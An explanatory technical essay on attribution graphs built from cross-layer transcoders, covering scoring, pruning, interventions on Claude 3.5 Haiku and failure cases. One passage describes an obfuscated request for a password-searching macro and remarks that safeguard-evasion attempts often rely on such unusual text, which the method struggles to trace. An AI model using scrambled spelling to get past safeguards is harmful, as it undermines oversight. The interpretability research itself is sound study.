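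Write x(ℓ) for the residual stream at layer ℓ and y(ℓ) for the real output of the MLP there. The transcoder calculates:

feature activity: a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(W_enc(ℓ) x(ℓ))

imitated output: ŷ(ℓ) = W_dec(1→ℓ) a(1) + W_dec(2→ℓ) a(2) + … + W_dec(ℓ→ℓ) a(ℓ)

The encoder weights W_enc determine what each feature responds to, and the decoder weights W_dec determine what it writes to each layer. JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Training minimises the squared difference between ŷ and y, summed over the layers, plus a penalty that grows as more features become active. A heavier penalty leaves fewer active features to read but makes ŷ a less accurate match for y.

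| | 18-layer research model | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Features in the largest transcoder | 10 million | 30 million |
| Features active per token, on average | 88 | 235 |
| Normalised reconstruction error | about 11.5% | 21.7% |

The reconstruction error is the size of the mismatch relative to the size of the activity the transcoder is supposed to reproduce. On this measure, the features miss about a fifth of the activity in Haiku's MLP layers. The share of answers the stand-in gets wrong is a separate quantity, because a small mismatch can change an answer and a large one can leave it unchanged.

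To measure the effect on answers, Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the MLP layers of the 18-layer model with the transcoder. The modified model's most likely next token matched the original's in about 50% of cases. They tested only tokens that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence, which leaves out the easiest cases. Errors also build up across layers, because a mismatch in an early layer changes the input to later features, and the transcoder was trained only on the original model's activity.

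Letting features write to many layers shortens the explanation but can hide steps. With ordinary transcoders, the graph for the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" contains a path of seven consecutive features that all stand for Copenhagen. The cross-layer version merges them into features in the first layer, which removes repetition and lowers the risk that one missing feature breaks the chain. But in the longer graph, the Copenhagen features also activate a Denmark feature, and the two kinds of feature then reinforce each other. The cross-layer graph shows none of this. If the original model does work this way, the shorter graph is wrong about the mechanism, which can happen even when the transcoder reproduces every layer's output perfectly.

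### Frozen attention and error nodes

For each prompt, the researchers build a local replacement model corrected to agree with Haiku, because a stand-in that often gives a different answer can't explain why Haiku's answer was "Austin". They run Haiku on the prompt, record its attention patterns and the values it uses for rescaling, and hold these fixed. They also add back whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce at each layer and token position.

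The corrections guarantee that the stand-in matches Haiku's activity and logits exactly on that prompt, so the match is not evidence for the explanation. Much worse features would give the same match with larger corrections.

Freezing attention has a mathematical purpose. Once the attention weights are constants, the influence of one feature on another is linear, so the researchers can calculate it exactly for the stand-in:

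edge from s to t = activity of s × weight from s to t

The weight is the sum over every direct route from s to t through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads. If a Texas feature has an activity of 3 and its weight to a "say Austin" feature is 0.5, the edge is 1.5. A feature's total input is the sum of the edges that reach it, and the feature is active if this sum exceeds its threshold.

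The result is an attribution graph with four kinds of node: the tokens of the prompt, the active features, the likely output tokens, and error nodes, which stand for the added corrections. An error node influences other nodes but has no inputs of its own, so a researcher who traces an answer backwards has to stop there. Because the method freezes attention, the graph can show that information about Dallas reached the end of the prompt, but not why the attention heads moved it there. The graph also omits features that are inactive on the prompt, even when the answer depends on their being suppressed.

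Ameisen and colleagues report that these graphs can have millions of edges even for short prompts. At Haiku's average of 235 active features per token, a ten-token prompt has 2,350 active features, which form about 2.8 million pairs. Not every pair can have an edge, because features influence only later layers and never earlier tokens.

### Scoring a graph by its error nodes

Two scores measure how much of such a graph comes from features and how much from error. To calculate them, the researchers take the absolute value of every edge and rescale the inputs of each node so that they add up to 1. They arrange these numbers in a matrix A, with a row for each receiving node and a column for each source. The strength of a path is the product of its edges, and the influence matrix B adds up the paths of every length:

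B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

A holds the direct edges, A² holds the paths with two edges, and so on. The matrix I is the identity. The row of B for the output token gives each node's total influence on the answer. If several output tokens are likely, the researchers average their rows, weighted by probability.

Consider a graph with only one feature:

| Receiving node | Input from the prompt | Input from the feature | Input from error |
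|---|---|---|---|
| Feature | 0.8 | – | 0.2 |
| Output | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 |

The prompt influences the output directly (0.1) and through the feature (0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56), which makes 0.66. Error does so directly (0.2) and through the feature (0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14), which makes 0.34. The replacement score is the prompt's share of this total:

replacement score = 0.66 / (0.66 + 0.34) = 0.66

The graph completeness score looks at each node's immediate inputs instead. It is the share that doesn't come from error, averaged over the nodes, with more weight for nodes that influence the output more. The output has a weight of 1 and the feature has a weight of 0.7:

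graph completeness score = (1 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.8) / (1 + 0.7) = 0.80

Despite the name, it has little to do with the completeness score for circuits, and here a high value is good.

The replacement and completeness scores diverge as paths get longer. In a simple chain where every node takes 0.2 of its input from error, graph completeness stays at 0.80 at any length, while the replacement score falls to 0.8³ = 0.51 after three links and 0.8⁵ = 0.33 after five. This difference probably accounts for much of the advantage of cross-layer transcoders. For the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the 18-layer model completes with "telephone", the cross-layer graph scored 0.61 for replacement and 0.80 for completeness. With ordinary transcoders, completeness was almost the same at 0.78, but replacement was only 0.37.

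Both scores leave out two of the losses described above. Neither counts frozen attention as an error, so a graph could score a perfect 1 without explaining why information moved between words. The calculation also uses absolute values, so a feature that pushes against "Austin" counts as much as one that pushes towards it. The scores measure how far a researcher can trace the stand-in's activity back to the prompt, not whether Haiku takes the same steps.

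### Scores for open models in 2026

Other researchers can now make these graphs for models with public weights, using free software announced in Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (May 2025). The announcement cautions that the graphs only "(partially)" reveal a model's steps. Others have since reported some scores much higher than those for the 18-layer model, but the scores are not comparable.

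In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) trained cross-layer transcoders for GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. They report replacement scores of about 0.8 and graph completeness of about 0.95. One GPT-2 graph, for the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", had a replacement score of 0.77. The models, the prompts and the number of active features all differ from Anthropic's. The transcoders also explain only 70–80% of the variation in MLP activity. This fit looks worse than the 18-layer model's, which had an error of 11.5%, although the two measures may be defined differently. A higher replacement score for one model therefore doesn't establish that its features are better than another model's.

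Even within one model, imitating the output more closely doesn't guarantee a better graph. In a joint replication by Anthropic and four other organisations, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues trained transcoders for GPT-2 further to bring the full replacement model's predictions closer to the original's. This improved the predictions but not the replacement score.

The share of matching tokens depends just as much on the test. In *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report that replacement models for Qwen-3, a family of open models, matched the originals on 97–99% of prompts. Each prompt asks the model to store, update or look up facts about a user, and ends partway through a fixed format. In the update task, for example, the next word has to be one of four commands. Ameisen and colleagues got about 50% on varied text from which they had removed the most confident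 predictions, so the difference is weak evidence of which replacement model is more accurate.

A node can also stand for a feature that describes a whole turn of a conversation. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) apply the two scores to graphs of this kind in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*. They average the activity of Qwen-2.5-7B over all the tokens in a turn before looking for features. Averaging keeps the graph of a long conversation small, but it loses the details of individual words, on which the Dallas explanation depends.

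### Pruning the graph

A researcher can't read a graph with millions of edges, so Ameisen and colleagues next delete most of it. They rank the nodes by influence on the output and keep the top ones that together account for about 80% of that influence. They then keep the edges that carry about 98% of the remaining influence. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500. They chose both thresholds by hand and call them arbitrary.

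When they score a pruned graph, they count the deleted nodes as error, which puts a price on the deletion. The following figures are for one prompt that asks for an acronym, not for the Dallas prompt:

| Influence kept | Nodes | Graph completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

Cutting the graph from 236 nodes to 55 removes 181 nodes and lowers the score by 0.17. Cutting it from 55 to 27 removes only 28 more but lowers the score by another 0.12, which is over four times as much per node. There is no obvious boundary between the important part of the graph and the rest.

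Researchers can also get a small graph by training the transcoder to use fewer features. In the joint replication's tests on GPT-2, the best approach was to allow roughly five to ten times more active features than the final graph should contain, and then prune.

Lindsey and colleagues put the graphs for Haiku through an additional round of pruning, first marking nodes of interest so that the program would keep them. They also merged the error nodes at each token position into one, so the published graph no longer shows in which layer the unexplained activity enters. The pruned graph already reflects some human judgement about what matters. It is still too complicated to take in at once, because pruned graphs often have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges.

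### Grouping features into boxes

Each box in the published diagram is a supernode, a group of features that the researchers judged to play the same role. Ameisen and colleagues give an example in which the 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Three features are active on the word "Digital", each responding to the word in different contexts or with different capitalisation. Only the word's first letter, D, matters for the acronym, so one box can represent all three features.

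Grouping is necessary partly because transcoder features tend to be narrower than the concepts people want to talk about. The team wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Larger transcoders imitate the model more closely, but their features were also more specific, so they need more grouping.

A box hides the differences among its features. One of the Texas features in the Dallas graph responds to text about law and government in Texas. The label "Texas" is reasonable here because the answer doesn't involve law, but the same feature could matter for a different reason in a prompt about a court case. Other features fit their label less well. In the 18-layer model's graph for the sport Michael Jordan plays, the box for Jordan includes a feature that responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to his name.

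The arrows between boxes are averages. For each feature in the target box, the researchers take the share of its input that comes from the source box. They average these shares, giving more weight to features that receive more of their input from outside their own box. Suppose the target box has two features. The first takes 0.6 of its input from "Texas" and gets all its input from outside the box. The second takes 0.2 from "Texas" and gets half its input from outside. The arrow then has a strength of

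(1 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2) / (1 + 0.5) = 0.47

although neither feature has a connection of that strength.

Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate grouping features, for instance by clustering those with similar connections, but no method covered all the cases they wanted to illustrate. They did not measure how coherent their groups are and left that for readers to judge. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes a clustering technique to reduce the manual work of making and labelling supernodes. Barez and colleagues caution that such circuits depend on the quality of their features.

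### The unscored final diagram

The Dallas diagram includes boxes for "Dallas", "Texas", "capital", "say a capital" and "say Austin". "Dallas" promotes "Texas", and "capital" promotes "say a capital". "Texas" and "say a capital" both promote "say Austin", which raises the logit of the answer.

Some of what the researchers omitted at this stage is routine. On most prompts, many of the active features have an obvious function, and Lindsey and colleagues call the circuits these features form "boring". In an addition problem, for example, some features indicate that the text is about numbers, and others make the model more likely to output a number. The model needs these features to answer, but they don't determine which number it gives.

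More surprisingly, the diagram also omits a feature that Lindsey and colleagues found in a late layer, which suppresses "Austin" in places where it is the likely next word. Someone who saw only the diagram would therefore conclude that everything in the model promotes the answer. Lindsey and colleagues found a similar feature in another example and suspect that such features regulate the model's confidence, but they are unsure of the exact role. Head 10.7 in GPT-2 small, which lowers the logit of the correct name, is a comparable case.

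The final diagram has no score of its own. The replacement and completeness scores apply to graphs, and Ameisen and colleagues chose not to measure whether the selected boxes are sufficient to produce the behaviour. The diagrams deliberately leave out necessary but boring parts, so they argue that a low score would be hard to interpret. That is a fair objection to the usual faithfulness score, which would penalise missing "boring" features as heavily as missing Texas features. But without a score, the Dallas diagram has no figure that others could dispute, as they disputed the 87% for the name-completion circuit.

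As a possible remedy, Ameisen and colleagues suggest comparing a family of related prompts, setting aside the features that are active on all of them, and measuring how much of the remainder a diagram contains. For the Dallas prompt, the family might be the same sentence with other cities. They left this for future work.

### Inhibiting Dallas and replacing Texas

Because the graph describes the stand-in, Lindsey and colleagues tested the diagram by intervening in Haiku itself. They fixed the labels and groups before looking at the results, so they could not adjust the boxes to fit.

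In the first set of tests, the researchers inhibited one group of features at a time. Inhibiting "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but left "say a capital" largely unchanged, and Haiku named other state capitals. Inhibiting "capital" weakened "say a capital" and "say Austin" but hardly affected "Texas". When they inhibited "say a capital", Haiku continued with something other than a capital. The two lines in the diagram therefore behave as separate contributions, one for the place and the other for the kind of answer.

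The second test targets the intermediate step. Lindsey and colleagues made a graph for the same sentence with "Oakland" instead of "Dallas". In this graph, "California" replaces "Texas" and "say Sacramento" replaces "say Austin". When they then inhibited the Texas features and activated the California features on the Dallas prompt, Haiku answered "Sacramento".

This swap is less conclusive in one respect than the price swap in Alpaca, where the new answer differed from the answers to both original prompts. "Sacramento" is also Haiku's answer to the Oakland prompt, so we can't tell from the output alone whether the injected features represent California or the answer "Sacramento". The evidence that they represent California is the texts that activate them and the graph's separate group of features for saying "Sacramento", which the researchers did not inject. A sharper test would be to make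 the same swap in a prompt that asks a different question about Texas, such as its largest city. If the features represent California, Haiku should then answer "Los Angeles".

The strength of the interventions also limits what they show. To change the output, the researchers often had to push features to a negative multiple of their normal activity, since setting them to zero did too little. When they added features from another prompt, they often had to make them much more active than usual. Swaps involving places other than US states needed especially large increases. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the features capture only part of the mechanism, so a stronger push has to compensate for the rest. An exaggerated push can show that a group of features can control the answer, but not how much the group contributes without intervention.

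Some of the agreement with the graph is also automatic. A cross-layer feature writes to many layers, so the researchers choose a last layer for the intervention, fix the altered MLP outputs up to that layer and let the model run normally afterward. Within the fixed range, the direct effect of one feature on another follows from the same weights that produced the edge in the graph, so the experiment can't contradict that edge. The informative results are the effects in later layers and, above all, the change in Haiku's answer, which Lindsey and colleagues regard as the most important validation. Wider tests on the 18-layer model found that the stand-in's predictions grew less reliable over more layers.

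### The route that bypasses Texas

The graph also contains direct positive connections from "Dallas" features to "Austin" features that bypass Texas, as one might expect if the model had partly memorised the association between the two cities. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that Haiku performs genuine two-step reasoning on this prompt alongside the shortcut. Within the two-step route, "Texas" and "say a capital" likewise raise the logit of "Austin" both directly and through "say Austin".

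Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, showed the same mixture in the joint replication. Its graph for the prompt "The state containing Dallas has its capital in" included both a Texas step and direct paths from Dallas to Austin.

The experiments do not establish how much each route contributes in Haiku. Inhibiting "Dallas" weakens both routes at once. The California swap shows that the injected state features can outweigh the shortcut, but the result would be the same whether the shortcut normally supplies a tenth of the answer or half. The graph is also a biased guide to each route's share. Lindsey and colleagues point out that cross-layer transcoders make long-range connections much more prominent. A more careful version of the one-sentence explanation would be that Haiku gets from Dallas to Austin partly by way of Texas.

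The Dallas prompt is also one of the method's successes. The graphs gave the researchers satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even for those prompts, Lindsey and colleagues write that a faithful description would apparently require "an overwhelmingly large causal graph", and that the mechanism almost always involves more than they describe.

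## Tests of attribution graphs, and prompts where they miss the computation

An attribution graph describes a stand-in for the model, so the path from Dallas to Texas to Austin is at first only a hypothesis about Claude 3.5 Haiku. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that the path became a finding when researchers replaced Texas with California inside Haiku and the answer changed to "Sacramento". But an intervention doesn't test every part of a graph, because the way researchers intervene guarantees some of the predicted effects.

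### Constrained patching

A researcher who removes a cross-layer feature by subtracting its contribution from each layer as the model runs can count its effect twice. Suppose the feature writes to layers 2 and 3. In the original model, the activity in layer 2 may help cause the activity in layer 3. Layer 3 would then change once because layer 2 was altered and again because of the subtraction. Over many layers, this double counting can greatly exaggerate the feature's effect.

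Ameisen and colleagues avoid the problem with constrained patching, the method used in the Dallas experiments. They calculate the altered MLP outputs in advance and hold them constant up to a chosen layer, so a change in one of these layers can't alter the MLP outputs of later ones.

Suppose a graph contains a path from feature A to B to C to the answer, and the researcher inhibits A in all the layers between A and B. With attention also fixed, the only change that reaches B is the reduction in A's direct contribution, so B's activity has to fall. Ameisen and colleagues write that they get this effect "for free". C comes later, where the original MLP layers can respond, so a drop in C or in the answer is evidence for the path. According to Lindsey and colleagues, these later effects can contradict the graph either because mechanisms missing from it overwhelm a direct effect or because the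 original model doesn't contain the indirect chain.

The choice of the intervention's last layer also affects the result. In the graph for "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the 18-layer research model completes with "DAG", the "Analytics" features act mostly through "say DA_" and similar features in layer 13 and beyond. If the intervention range includes those layers, the researchers hold the outputs of these intermediate features fixed, so the measured effect on the answer should shrink. A variant called iterative patching recalculates the features within the range, but its errors can cascade because it repeatedly converts activity into features and back.

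### Predicted and measured effects

In a more systematic test, Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature in the research model's graphs for 20 prompts and recorded how much each later feature changed. They compared these changes with the influence the graphs assigned to each pair of features. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean that both methods ranked the pairs identically and 0 that the rankings were unrelated. Few pairs had a large predicted influence and no measured effect, or the reverse. A feature's total influence in the graph was also a better predictor of how much removing it would change the model's output than its activity or its direct edge to the output.

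The rank correlation of 0.72 is good evidence that the graphs identify the features that matter, but it doesn't test whether the predicted effect sizes are right. The researchers also ignored signs, so a pair counts as a success even if the graph shows one feature exciting another that it actually inhibits. Each ablation covered the feature's own layer and the next two, a range they call arbitrary. Direct effects on features within that range agree with the graph automatically, and the correlation doesn't separate them from other effects.

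A stricter test makes the same change in the stand-in and in the original model, then compares what happens to their internal activity. One layer after the change, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means that they point in the same direction. The normalised squared error was about 0.4, on a scale where predicting no effect at all would normally score 1. These two figures are consistent with each other. If both effects were equally large, a cosine similarity of 0.8 would produce an error of

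2 − 2 × 0.8 = 0.4

so the mismatch at this point could be entirely one of direction.

The discrepancies grew over later layers. The direction of the effect drifted gradually, but its size could become completely wrong. Ameisen and colleagues suspect this is because the stand-in keeps the rescaling values from the unaltered run, while the original model recalculates them. Larger transcoders reproduced the model's ordinary activity more accurately, but they were slightly worse at predicting the direction of a change's effects and worse at predicting their size.

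*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) also finds that reconstructing an MLP's output accurately is not enough to preserve the model's predictions. It compares transcoders with MLP replacements made from the model's own most active neurons plus small learned corrections. The transcoders reproduced the MLP's output about as accurately as these replacements but changed the model's predictions substantially more.

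We can't use the research model's figures to judge how accurate the Dallas graph is, because that graph describes Haiku. But the figures suggest that its predictions about the next layer are fairly reliable, and that its predictions about long chains of features are much less reliable and need the most checking.

### Choices that make confirmation easier

Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that this decay seems at odds with their case studies, where interventions usually worked. But the case studies were an easier test, because the researchers altered whole groups of features at once and checked mainly whether other groups and the answer changed in the expected direction. They also tried several choices of last layer for each group's intervention and used the one with the largest effect.

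The researchers also chose how strong to make the intervention. In the "DAG" example, reversing the sign of the "say _A" group had only a minor effect on the answer until they made the intervention five times as strong. They point out that this group contains one feature, while "say D_" contains six, so a single strength can't suit every group.

Trying interventions at many layers and strengths gives a wrong hypothesis more chances to pass the test. One safeguard is to check that feature groups off the predicted path stay unchanged under the same settings. The Dallas experiments included a partial check of this kind, in which inhibiting "capital" hardly affected "Texas".

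For the research model, Ameisen and colleagues also held the attention patterns fixed during these interventions, as they do when they build a graph. These patterns can't change in either the graph or the altered model, so the tests can't reveal a mistake about attention.

### "Sally" and the missing attention step

On some prompts, the most important step happens in attention. Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The attribution graph contains direct edges from "Sally" features on the first mention of the name to the answer. It shows that Haiku copied the name, which anyone could guess from the prompt, but not how Haiku selected that word. In the usual account of induction heads, a head attends to "Sally" because the word before it matches the current word, "Aunt". Earlier methods could find this step, so Ameisen and colleagues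 concede that their own might count as "a kind of regression" here.

The omission matters more when the answer is harder to guess. In one prompt, Haiku has to choose the year World War II ended from 1776 (A), 1945 (B) and 1865 (C), and it answers B. The graph traces this answer to a feature that is active on text following "(B)", but doesn't show how Haiku identified 1945 as correct. Freezing the attention patterns fixes the answer, so the choice must pass through attention. The researchers found three features that are active on the correct option, and activating them on option C made Haiku answer "C", but they could only conjecture how the attention heads used these features.

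A word can also look irrelevant because attribution graphs don't show what determines where the model attends. "National" has almost no influence in the "DAG" graph, but Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affects where the model attends. They write that this omission makes their graphs "essentially useless" in many cases.

The standard graph scores wouldn't reveal any of these failures, because they don't count frozen attention as an error.

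### A refusal hidden by error nodes

Another prompt, written with scrambled spelling and erratic capital letters, asks for an Office macro that searches for passwords, and the model refuses. Features related to refusal are active at the end of the prompt, but almost every node on the scrambled words is an error node. Error nodes have no inputs, so the researchers couldn't trace the refusal any further. The model may have deciphered the request or reacted to the strange spelling, and the graph can't show which.

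Ameisen and colleagues are not surprised, because the text is very unlike what the transcoder usually has to imitate. Failing on unusual text is a serious weakness for studying attempts to get around a model's safeguards, which often rely on such text. But readers can see the failure in the error nodes, and a score that counts those nodes should drop.

The researchers suggest larger transcoders, training on the kind of text under study, and ways of tracing backwards through the error nodes. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) lets the transcoder's layers share one budget of active features. This design had the highest scores of four on a set of 100 prompts. With the same budget of 360 features per token, it beat a version with separate budgets by 0.04 on the replacement score and 0.008 on graph completeness. The gains are small, and an average over 100 prompts can't show whether one very unusual prompt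 would become traceable.

### Features that matter because they are inactive

A third kind of omission is a feature that another feature has suppressed to zero. An edge's value is its source feature's activity multiplied by a weight, so the suppressed feature's outgoing edges are all zero and the graph leaves it out.

Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku which sport Michael Jordan plays, and it answered "Basketball". When they asked about Michael Batkin, an invented name, it replied with an apology that it couldn't find such a person. They concluded that a group of "can't answer" features is active by default in conversations with a user, and that features for familiar people and known answers suppress it. An ordinary attribution graph for the Jordan question would show what promotes "Basketball" but not the suppression of the features that would otherwise lead to an apology.

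The researchers found the suppressed features by comparing the two prompts, concentrating on features active on at least one of them. The "can't answer" features were all inactive or weaker on the Jordan prompt, so the researchers added them to the Jordan graph by hand. When they activated the "known answer" features on the Batkin prompt, Haiku named a seemingly random sport, in some cases chess. When they inhibited the "known answer" features on the Jordan prompt, Haiku sometimes replied with words such as "Underspecified".

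The "unknown name" features supposedly promote the apology, but activating them on the Jordan prompt did not produce a refusal. The other interventions worked only when they were strong compared with the features' normal activity. Lindsey and colleagues take this as a sign that they have found only part of the mechanism.

The same features help explain a false answer. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku named a famous one that he did not write. Several "known answer" features were weakly active, apparently because his name was familiar, and inhibiting them strongly enough made Haiku decline to answer. To explain the error, a researcher has to explain why the "can't answer" features stayed inactive. Comparing prompts works only if the researcher can think of a suitable second prompt. Ameisen and colleagues suggest searching instead for inactive features that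 would become active after a single ablation, but they have not developed the idea.

### Adding attention to the graphs

In July 2025, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, added the missing explanation of attention. A head decides how much to attend to an earlier position by calculating a score from two vectors, the residual stream at the current position (q) and at the earlier one (k):

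score = qᵀ W k

Here W is a matrix of the head's weights. If each vector is a sum of features, the score is a sum too. With two features on each side, it has four terms:

score = q₁ᵀWk₁ + q₁ᵀWk₂ + q₂ᵀWk₁ + q₂ᵀWk₂

Each term shows how much one pair of features contributes to the score. In practice there are also terms for constants and for activity that the features don't capture.

The researchers give an example in which Aunt Sally becomes Aunt Mary Sue. The prompt ends with "Aunt Mary", and Haiku continues with "Sue". The heads that attend to the earlier "Sue" depend on these pairs:

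| Feature at the second "Mary" | "Token after Mary" feature at "Sue" | "Name of aunt or uncle" feature at "Sue" |
|---|---|---|
| "Mary" | Strong | Weak |
| "Name of aunt or uncle" | Weak | Strong |

The heads therefore match the specific word and the kind of name separately. Kamath and colleagues call even this description a dramatic oversimplification, because other pairs also contribute.

To connect the scores to a graph, the researchers must also know which heads carry each edge. This is difficult with transcoders because an edge between distant layers can pass through many heads in sequence. If each layer has 12 heads and a direct route, an edge across five layers has 13⁵, or about 370,000, possible routes, not counting stops at other words. The researchers therefore replaced the transcoders with sparse autoencoders, which describe the contents of the residual stream as features instead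 of imitating a layer's computation. With one at every layer, an edge no longer passes through chains of heads across several layers, though several heads in one layer can still contribute to it. But one feature's influence on another through an MLP layer is then no longer linear, and an edge may describe only how the model behaves very close to that prompt.

### New explanations and new gaps

On the original "Sally" prompt, one set of heads marks the first "Sally" as the word after "Aunt". Other heads later attend to it, partly because it is a name and partly because it is an aunt's name. To test this, Kamath and colleagues weakened the "name of aunt or uncle" features on "Sally", but only where the relevant heads calculate attention. Haiku stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts. Kamath and colleagues had to intervene on 3–10% of all heads, but needed fewer than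 half as many when they froze the attention of the rest. They suspect that other heads had been compensating, as the backup heads do in GPT-2 small.

The method also supported the earlier conjecture about the multiple-choice question. The relevant heads tend to attend to options with "correct answer" features, and do so more strongly when the context calls for a choice. The researchers could now explain the attention step, but not how Haiku recognised 1945 as correct. Features for the year and for the end of the war were involved, though error nodes hid the inputs from other words.

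Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. Kamath and colleagues found that one set of attention heads attends to "banana" when the colour fits, and another set does so when it doesn't. The features on "banana" were broadly similar for both questions, and the main difference was which heads carried the information. The original graphs would have missed this difference because they add up the contributions of all heads. The researchers had expected Haiku to recall the colour of bananas and compare it with the colour in the question, but they found no clear evidence of this.

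The researchers tested this by weakening one "yellow" feature and adding one "red" feature in the input to these heads. The answer changed from "Yes" to "No", even at moderate strength. This is more precise than pushing a whole group of features far beyond its normal range, although the researchers call their conclusions about these heads preliminary.

Explaining a score is also not the same as explaining where a head attends. A head turns its scores into attention weights by comparing all the positions:

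attention to a position = e^(its score) / (sum of e^(score) over all positions)

If one position scores 5 and ten others score 0, the first receives 94% of the attention. If one of the ten also scores 5, the first position's share falls to 49%, although its score hasn't changed. Kamath and colleagues can calculate the scores for every position, but they have to look for important competing positions by hand. They also leave out the effect of word order, which could matter if a text mentioned two different aunts. Suppressed features remain a problem, because a feature with no activity contributes nothing to the score.

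Another approach replaces the attention layers with interpretable components as well. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) did this in a two-layer model and recovered the induction mechanism in a graph, but the model was too limited to show more interesting behaviour. Kamath and colleagues also tried a transcoder-like replacement for attention, but errors accumulated until error nodes dominated the graphs.

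In 2026, many researchers still used the simpler graphs. Barez and colleagues describe circuit tracing as a method that replaces the MLP layers and keeps the model's own attention. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), which looks for signs that language models plan ahead, freezes the attention patterns and traces only the 7,500 most influential features. *DifFRACT* (2026) extends the method to models that generate images, with attention fixed. Such a graph can explain how a model used the information it retrieved, but if the answer depended on which information it retrieved, researchers need to analyze attention separately.

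## Transcoders that reach the right output by a different mechanism

Error nodes show researchers where a transcoder failed to reproduce a layer's output. But a transcoder can also reproduce the output perfectly while calculating it differently from the model. The graph then shows no error, even though its mechanism is wrong. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, compares the problem to sorting, where different algorithms put a list in the same order. Mechanistic faithfulness requires the transcoder to calculate the output the same way the original layer does.

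The problem arose when researchers moved from sparse autoencoders to transcoders. A sparse autoencoder's features may be awkward to use, but they won't mislead anyone about what the model's activity contains. A transcoder replaces a calculation, so it can be wrong about how the model does that calculation. Olah, a researcher at Anthropic, admits that he underestimated how large this change was. He also thinks there is a limit to how wrong an ordinary transcoder can be, because it replaces one layer at a time and has to match the real output after each. Similarly, two sorting programs would probably have to be the same if their memory matched after every step.

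His toy model shows that a mismatch can occur even within one step. He calls the note very preliminary and asks readers to treat it like early results a colleague shares for a few minutes at a lab meeting.

### A feature for one repeated input

The network in the toy model takes a list of numbers and returns their absolute values. For each number it calculates

y_i = ReLU(x_i) + ReLU(−x_i)

where ReLU sets negative values to zero. An input of −0.4 therefore gives 0 + 0.4. The correct explanation has two features per number, one for positive values and one for negative values. When Olah trained a transcoder on inputs whose entries were either zero or random values between −1 and 1, it learned almost exactly these features.

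He then repeated one input many times in the transcoder's training data:

p = [1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …]

With p making up 5% of the data, the transcoder learned an extra feature that adds this to the output:

p × ReLU(λ p·x − b)

Here p·x is the sum of the first three numbers in the input, and λ and b are constants that make the feature respond to p. Suppose λ is 1 and b is 2. When the input is p, the sum is 3, the ReLU gives 1, and the feature outputs p, which is the right answer. The correct explanation needs three active features to produce this output, while the new feature produces it alone. But the network has no special mechanism for p. For the input [0.9, 1, 1], the network returns [0.9, 1, 1], while the new feature alone returns [0.9, 0.9, 0.9].

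A transcoder learns such a feature only if its training data repeats an input and training rewards keeping few features active. Olah varied the amount of repetition and the strength of this reward, and found that their product determined whether these features formed.

Language models probably memorise some texts, and a faithful transcoder should show this, so a feature for one input isn't always a mistake. But someone who finds such a feature in a real transcoder can't tell from the transcoder alone whether the model memorised the text.

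### Matching the Jacobians

The invented feature gives the right output on p for the wrong reasons, and these show up in the Jacobian, a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. For the first three numbers at p, with the same λ and b, the tables are:

| Input that changes | Effect on y₁, y₂, y₃ in the network | Effect through the invented feature |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
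| x₂ | 0, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
| x₃ | 0, 0, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |

Olah proposes to penalise the difference between the two tables during training:

‖J_MLP − J_transcoder‖²

This is the sum of the squared differences between their entries, which is 6 here. Calculating every entry would be far too expensive for a real model, so he changes the input in a random direction v and compares the effects:

‖J_MLP v − J_transcoder v‖²

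Averaging this over many directions gives the same quantity up to a constant. In the example, the average is again 6 if each entry of v is 1 or −1 at random.

The penalty removed the invented feature from the toy model, although the features for the first three numbers were still slightly distorted. A transcoder could still get around this penalty by learning barely active features with large weights. These features would add little to the sparsity penalty but could change the Jacobian a lot.

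A perfect match may not be desirable. Real models seem to spread features over neurons that also represent other things. If one active feature is spread over ten neurons, Olah expects the Jacobian to contain one large component for that feature and nine small ones for whatever else the neurons represent. A good explanation should omit the small components. Researchers therefore don't know how close a match to aim for, because they don't know how much of a mismatch comes from omitting them.

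In real transcoders the mismatch is large. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* compares Jacobians in Gemma 3 4B using a similarity measure from *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, by Lindsey, Chen and colleagues. The similarity was about 0.3, where 1 would be a perfect match. Features that copy a single neuron of the original MLP accounted for nearly all of it, and the other features reached only about 0.05 on their own. The copies were also more stable. In most set-ups, they made up more than half of the features that reappeared when the researchers retrained transcoders from a different random start.

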